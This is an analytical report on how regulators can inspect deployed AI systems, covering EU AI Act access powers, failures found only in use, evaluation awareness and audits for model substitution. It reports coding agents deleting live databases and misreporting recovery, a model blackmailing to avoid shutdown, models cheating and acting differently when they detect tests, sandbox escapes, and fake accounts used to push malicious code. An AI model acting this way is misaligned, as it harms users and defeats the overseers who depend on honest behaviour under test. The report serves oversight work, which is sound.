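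These powers extend beyond the model itself towards the running system. The regulation does not define "system state", but the term could naturally include the text that other software has just passed to the model. If the provider's engineers can see which filters are active or read stored conversations, employee-level access might cover those too. This is open to dispute because the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 2 entitles the Commission to the necessary elements "of the general-purpose AI model concerned". A provider could argue that its chat product's interface is not one of those elements. A separate provision, Article 75a, covers on-site inspection.

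Article 92, like Article 91, does not cover the lender. But the lender's system prompt and the shortened conversations reach the provider's computers with every request, so an examiner with access to the hosting infrastructure might be able to see them there. The examiner would still not see whether the lender's staff answered the cases passed to them.

The list in Article 2 does not name training data, although searching it was important in solving the hidden-objective game. The Commission could seek it through employee-level access or an information request. By contrast, for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to providers' training and test data where they need it. They can see source code only when it is necessary for judging compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

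Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but will not reveal some of the most important decisions. Providers decide what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. An examiner could have the weights and never learn that the provider had stopped testing a week early to meet a launch date. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, and also reports a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The AI Office has shown interest in a similar idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

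### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to worry about opening up their models, because a competitor could profit from what an examiner learns and a criminal could misuse stolen weights or a list of weaknesses in the filters. Even grey-box access carries some risk, since next-word scores may reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

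Casper and colleagues reply that examiners can run most white-box tests without taking a copy. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the examiner sends the tests through a specially designed API, perhaps after trying them on a mock model. For unrestricted access, examiners can work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. They concede that nobody has worked out how to make such an API both flexible and secure, and that some results of internal tests could help an outsider reconstruct the weights.

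Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to respect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission's implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must look at the expert's security arrangements and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation sets no waiting period before a former expert may work for a competitor, so keeping know-how from reaching competitors depends largely on the duty of secrecy.

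One of the Commission's powers could weaken these safeguards. It can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's own access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Such logs could reveal the test questions, and a developer that knows them can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. But Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected and what they did, to protect against leaks. If weights went missing during an evaluation, it would be harder to establish who took them without a log. The Commission could keep its own log, but the regulation does not require one.

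Confidentiality also has exceptions. When the Commission moves to fine a provider, the provider has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. Under the regulation, a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the documents in full, but they may not share the contents with the company they represent. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. It may also give a company a week to object and then disclose information the company considers secret, if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately.

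The same rules may keep much of the evidence from the public. The 32 bias audits were available for a second reading, so New York State's auditors could show how much the city had overlooked. If the AI Office misreads a test of a secret model, few people outside the Commission and the company will be able to notice.

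## Which failures show up only once a system is in use?

People often discover faults in use that someone could have found earlier. If the lender's assistant fails because its software discards early messages, no test of the model alone would reveal the fault, but the lender could have tested the complete assistant before launch, without real customers. After any incident, it is therefore useful to ask whether someone with the documents or the model could have found the problem beforehand and, if not, what else they would have needed.

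Epic, a US supplier of medical record software, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. It had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays, and it separated high-risk from low-risk patients much less well than Epic's figures suggested. Reading Epic's documents would not have revealed this, but finding it did not require live use. The Michigan team compared the model's scores with hospital records, which a hospital could do before letting any alerts reach its staff.

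### Changed instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these replies were unprompted. Later that week xAI explained, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update to software upstream of the chatbot had started adding obsolete instructions to the model's input at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI took the chatbot offline.

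Its engineers then experimented with the instructions and identified three that had caused the problem. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another required it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In threads that already contained hate speech, the model followed these instructions by posting hate speech too.

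According to xAI, the fault was independent of the language model. If so, an inspector could not have found it by examining a copy of the weights. Requesting the system prompt might not have helped either, because the inspector could have received the approved text while other software was adding to it. The inspector would have needed to see the text that reached the model, or Grok's replies. xAI promised to publish its new system prompt, which is a good idea, but the published prompt might not include what the software adds later.

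The failure could arise only in the deployed system, but a test of the complete system could have caught it before the public encountered it. xAI said that it runs such tests after connecting a new model to the chatbot and before releasing it, but this change came through an update to other software. To check its repair, the company simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the failure. If it had simulated similar threads on 7 July, it would probably have seen the same behaviour.

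All of this comes from xAI's own account of its mistake. Musk blamed the chatbot on 9 July for being "too compliant to user prompts", a few days after he had advertised a significant improvement to Grok. A regulator would want the full history of changes before accepting that the model did not contribute to the failure.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

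OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring ones. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured such answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

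Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of tasks to measure things like coding, mathematics and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it when their ratings and habits were compared with those of other users. The only doubts came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

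OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged such conduct. It trusted the users over the testers. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

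This failure, which became famous in deployment, came mostly from the model, and a test for sycophancy would very likely have exposed it. Comparing OpenAI's rules with its list of pre-launch tests would also have shown that one rule had no test, and the testers' comments were a reason to look harder. Memory may have contributed in a way that only the full product would show. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

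The case also shows that evidence from live use can mislead, as the user trial did. An inspector who asked for customer satisfaction figures would have found them reassuring, because a flattering assistant can please people while giving them bad advice. The inspector would have learned more by reading a sample of the conversations.

### Long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after what the company called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that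 the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

Tests of the model could have revealed this, just as Peart and colleagues' scripted conversations exposed a related weakness, but a developer may not think to run such tests before launch. OpenAI learned from deployment which conversations it should have been testing. In its account of the GPT-4o update, the company admitted that it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

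OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new tests that imitate high-risk conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm others. Without the underlying rates, a regulator cannot work out from these percentages how many dangerous conversations still go wrong.

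The same update dealt with risks that spread over several conversations. Someone might hint at a plan to hurt another person in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in another a few days later, and neither chat may look alarming by itself. OpenAI now has a specially trained model write short "safety summaries" of such warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

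The summaries move part of the safeguard out of the main model. If the software fails to store a summary or retrieves it too late, Thursday's answer may be unsafe even though the model would have responded well with the right information. An examiner who has only the weights cannot find that fault. With a test account, an examiner could hold two conversations a few days apart and compare the answers with those from a single long conversation.

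### Tools and permissions

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build apps by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported, largely from Lemkin's own posts, that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration, but that the data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

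Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. Replit at the time used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, heise online explains, so an agent that was supposed to be experimenting could reach live records. Masad promised that separate databases would "prevent this categorically", The Stack reports.

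A technical description of Replit's set-up could have exposed the danger by showing that the agent had the power to delete live data. A test of the model could have shown that it sometimes disobeys an instruction to leave things alone. Together, these findings would have given enough reason to separate the development and live databases, even though neither would have proved that this agent would break this freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent now works with a development database while the published app uses another. An inspector can verify this on a live account by checking which database the agent's session connects to.

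The agent's explanation of its actions is weak evidence. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" in response to empty queries. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. Investigators should rely on the record of commands, which shows what the agent did, and treat its explanation as more model output.

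A similar deletion in 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the company hosting its data published accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates it to 24 April. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when some login details failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

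Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could reverse the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately.

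The two accounts conflict on some points. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. Crane also believed the backups were lost, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. He restored the service from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and the company later recovered the data. It has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

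Each company could have described its own part accurately without revealing the danger. Railway's interface carried out a request with a valid token, as it would for any program. Crane had written rules against destructive actions into the project, and Cursor advertised safeguards against them in its documentation. The PocketOS case fits well with Reed and colleagues' argument that a risk can come from the interaction of technologies made by different suppliers and stay hidden until a customer uses them.

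A reader could have learned from Railway's documentation that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. A test of the model might have shown how readily it uses passwords that nobody gave it. But probably no document recorded that an unrelated file on PocketOS's side held a token with unrestricted permissions, since Crane didn't know what the token could do. To find it, someone would have had to look through the files the agent could read and check what each password in them allowed. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the real limits have to be in the permissions. The case supports him, since the agent could not have deleted the volume with a token limited to web addresses, whatever it had decided.

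### What people do with the answers

Some failures occur even when no component is broken. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a health problem. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

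The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing a response than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

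In the transcripts of their conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, partly because people left out important details. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

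Much more got lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the person's final answer. A chatbot suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A doctor would have asked further questions and narrowed the list. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the accepted one in 66 cases.

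The usual substitutes for human testing were poor predictors of how people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues tried the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced their participants with language models instructed to act as patients. These simulated users did considerably better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right response in 57.3%. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right response either every time or never. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's, and their success at choosing a response was only weakly related.

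Bean and colleagues found this failure in an experiment with people, without needing a deployed product, and they recommend such experiments before any public launch in healthcare. Documents and tests of the model alone would not have shown it. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or panic and describe it worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but we cannot assume from this study that people will use it any better.

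*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in cases written by researchers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raised the question of how much of this was due to the test's exam-like format. Its researchers could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested other models through the API and found that results changed when the messages resembled those of patients. The two papers leave open how ChatGPT Health performs with real patients.

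### Would better simulation catch these failures?

One could object that a developer with enough imagination could have found all of these failures in a laboratory by simulating hateful threads, month-long conversations, forgotten passwords and confused patients, so nobody would need to inspect the live system. This objection should be taken seriously because OpenAI and xAI did build simulations of this sort after their incidents.

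Simulated patients can at least reproduce the general problem that Bean and colleagues found. *VeriSim* (2026) made its simulated patients communicate less clearly, and the accuracy of three medical models fell by 15.6 to 22.4 percentage points. In an example from *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a model correctly diagnosed heart failure when the simulated patient emphasised the important details, but missed it when a patient with the same illness was vague. However, reproducing a drop in accuracy that has already been measured is easier than predicting where the next one will occur.

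The best evidence on the limits of simulated users comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a common test in which an AI agent handles airline and shopping requests from a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer with the same agent and the same 165 tasks, and compared the results with those of 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

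The simulated customers made the agent's job too easy. They tended to give all the necessary details at once, stay polite and accept mistakes without complaint. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. Zhou and colleagues also scored each simulator out of 100 for its resemblance to people, averaging four measures of behaviour in conversation, one of how often the agent succeeded and one of the ratings the simulator gave afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

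More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. In a small trial, telling a simulator how it differed from people made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators and found a large gap in coding and writing tasks too. In medical training, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that simulated patients conveyed the clinical facts fairly well but differed from human actors in conversational style and emotion. The people in these comparisons were themselves mostly playing a part, and a customer who is really about to miss a flight may be even harder to deal with.

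How much this matters depends on the cause of the failure. A tester can check for flattery without imitating a realistic customer, by stating a wrong opinion and seeing whether the model agrees. Testing long conversations takes more work, but scripts can expose serious weaknesses if the developer knows what people talk about. Simulation is less useful for predicting which responses users will give a thumbs-up. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users rated the agent's conversations more favourably than people did, so their ratings would be a poor safeguard against a flattering model.

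Failures caused by changed instructions are hard to simulate because a test covers only the system as it was on the day of the test. Grok's obsolete instructions were introduced later. A company can repeat its tests after every change, but it may not realise that a change matters or know that one has happened. xAI's engineers did not expect a code update to alter Grok's personality, and a deployer may not be told that its provider has replaced the model.

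The dangerous details of an agent's tools and permissions are specific to each deployment and often unknown. A tester can leave a password exposed in a simulated company and measure how often an agent uses it. Such a test is worth running, and PocketOS could have learned from it about the risks of agents in general, but not about its own token. If Crane had known enough about the token to include it in a simulation, he could have deleted it instead.

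Human behaviour is the hardest thing to simulate, though a company can learn a lot by testing with people before launch. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. Such a trial would have revealed the problem in the medical study, but it would not reveal habits that take months to form. Reed and colleagues warn that employees who are supposed to judge an AI's recommendations may start approving them without thinking. The lender's specialists might read every transcript carefully in the first week and skim them by the third month, when the backlog has grown and the assistant has usually been right. An inspector would have to visit after the habit has formed, or use records of how long the staff spent on each case. Some models can also recognise a test, so even a perfect copy of a deployment may not show how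 they behave in the real one.

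## Does an AI system behave the same when it is being inspected?

An inspection can give a false picture of a deployment if the model recognises a test and acts differently, or if the firm shows the inspector something other than its normal operation. The lender could put its best people on the specialist team for the week of a visit, or connect the inspector's test account to a newer model. An honest lender would avoid the second problem but not the first, because the model may be able to tell from the text it receives that it is being tested.

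### How researchers measure test recognition

Test recognition, which research papers call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell an evaluation from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an early systematic measurement of it. Nine leading models were asked whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. Their results were measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect result is 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. People given the same task reached 0.92.

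*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updates the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally. Each answer counts as 1 if it indicates a test and 0 if it indicates real use, and the transcript's score is the average. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

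These scores depend on which questions the researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could yield only guesses from another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. They also found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A study that mixes transcripts from several developers' models may therefore partly measure which developer's model wrote them.

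A model that can recognise a test when asked may never raise the question unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined the ability to recognise a test separately from the tendency to raise the question, using four models that played research assistants at an AI company. Researchers can measure the tendency by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues regard this measure as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic likewise reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had a significant awareness of being evaluated that was "not always verbalized". Researchers with white-box access can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity.

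By late 2026, tests were finding high rates of unprompted recognition of evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the same figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, still less that it acted on it.

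Anthropic's own measure was stricter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this had influenced a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But the published results gave little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

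### Does recognition change behaviour?

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude found out that managers planned to shut it down. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. But the model's own answers determined which group each run fell into, and whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. The comparison therefore can't establish how much of the difference came from the model's belief about whether it was being tested.

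In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a tempting opportunity to cheat and tested the effect of adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, so the result is probably evidence about both.

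The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the tests peralice built to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. It also seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5. An inspector who relied on the purpose-built tests would have judged it too favorably.

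Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it has detected that its actions will have no consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger. Recognising a test can distort measurements of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a test of web research, then found and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases reflected something other than skill at web research.

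Researchers still disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six freely downloadable models, argues that no single metric can capture test recognition. It cites a 2026 paper whose title says awareness "Has Limited Effect on Behaviour" and another whose title says it "Inflates Measured Safety". Both could be right about different models and tasks, as the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests.

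### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Kovacs (2026) reported an improvement with the new model in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

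The rate of bad behaviour in a test is an average over runs where the model suspects a test and runs where it doesn't. If *s* is the share of runs with suspicion, *a* the rate of bad behaviour in those runs and *b* the rate in the others, the overall rate is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*. A regulator cares most about *b* if customers' conversations rarely arouse suspicion. Suppose *s* were 96%, AISI's figure for its own test. With an overall rate of 3.1%, *b* would be 3.1% if suspicion made no difference and 77.5% if suspicion prevented all bad behaviour, since all of it would then have come from the remaining 4% of runs. With Anthropic's stricter figure of 43% for *s*, the maximum would be 5.4%.

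These figures come from separate tests, so none of them estimates what Mythos 5.2 does in real use. They show that interpreting the sandbox result depends heavily on how often the model suspected a test there and what it did when it didn't, and nobody has published either. The fall from 39% is still good news, since Mythos 5 misbehaved often under the same conditions. Opus 5.5 had less measured awareness than Mythos 5.2 but a similarly low rate of 3.3%, which is weak evidence that suspicion doesn't fully explain the low rates.

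Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed over whether an earlier improvement of this kind came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did better.

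Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did, and publishing both rates. It could also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions altered safety-relevant behaviour. A regulator with white-box access could ask for this experiment, but the lender couldn't perform it on a model it reaches only through an API.

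### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

The best-known case of a product performing differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators used to measure exhaust fumes mainly in laboratories, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected these conditions from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

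Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the emissions limits in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

The university published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to the software until September 2015. In between, it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. The road measurements had shown that the cars behaved differently, but not why. Volkswagen explained the difference only after California's regulator ran more tests and threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

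The EU was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal, because researchers had long known that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test in ordinary traffic as well as the laboratory test on rollers. The laboratory test remained useful because its conditions are the same for every car.

Volkswagen's engineers intended their software to cheat, so investigators could look for the code and the people who had approved it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the provider intending it, so there may be no incriminating email or separate piece of code to find. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in normal use still works in both cases. But AI regulators mostly lack an equivalent of the portable emissions equipment, a way to measure normal operation well enough to compare it with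 the test.

### Checking which model the firm is serving

A provider or hosting company could give customers a different model from the one an evaluator approved. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical check for this. The same model may give two different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to compare many answers.

The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service under test, using the same prompts and settings. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. The auditor adds together the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To estimate how large a result chance alone would produce, the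 auditor repeatedly mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and redoes the calculation.

In simulations, with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test could usually also detect a small amount of extra training, even when that training was on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Replacing one model with another was even easier to detect, unless both came from the same family.

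Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run trusted copies for comparison. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one gave answers about as different from the published Llama model's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Several of Amazon's services also failed. Microsoft's and Together's services passed every test. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded Together.

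A failed test shows that findings about the published model may not apply to the service. It does not show that the service is worse or that the company meant to deceive anyone, since the company may have lowered precision to save money or got a setting wrong. The size of the statistical difference was moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers.

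The method is harder to use on the lender's model because its weights are secret. The lender could save a set of answers during its risk assessment and compare new ones with them every month. This would reveal if the model had changed while its name stayed the same, the problem that *Auditing a Moving Target* describes. A regulator with access to the weights could compare them with what the public API returns. Neither check would cover the lender's filters or how it trims old messages unless the auditor sent the same prompts through the complete assistant.

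A dishonest company could also recognise the auditor's queries and answer only those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) therefore presents a later version of the test, designed to avoid recognisable query patterns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines several forms of substitution and concludes that tests based only on text have serious limits when the change is subtle or the company adapts to the test. Next-word scores gave stronger evidence, but many services do not provide them.

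### Announced and unannounced inspections

Evidence from hospitals does not clearly show that surprise inspections find more problems than announced ones, which give a firm time to prepare. A nationwide randomised trial in Denmark, published by Ehlers and colleagues in 2017 as *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, found that surprise visits were no better at detecting quality problems. The Danish surveys checked compliance with a long list of standards, many of which would be hard to fix or fake in a few weeks.

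Staff may also change their behaviour when they know inspectors are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but the hospitals didn't know the exact dates in advance, so it probably reflects what staff did during the visits. An unannounced inspector at the lender might likewise see the specialists read transcripts that they normally skim.

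Advance notice matters more for software, because a firm can change a system prompt in minutes and restore it after the inspector leaves. In France, someone removed software before data protection inspectors came to examine it. But if inspectors arrive unannounced, the only engineer who understands the memory settings may be away. A firm with notice can prepare a test account, extract the right records and bring in its supplier. Without that help, an inspector may learn little about a complicated system.

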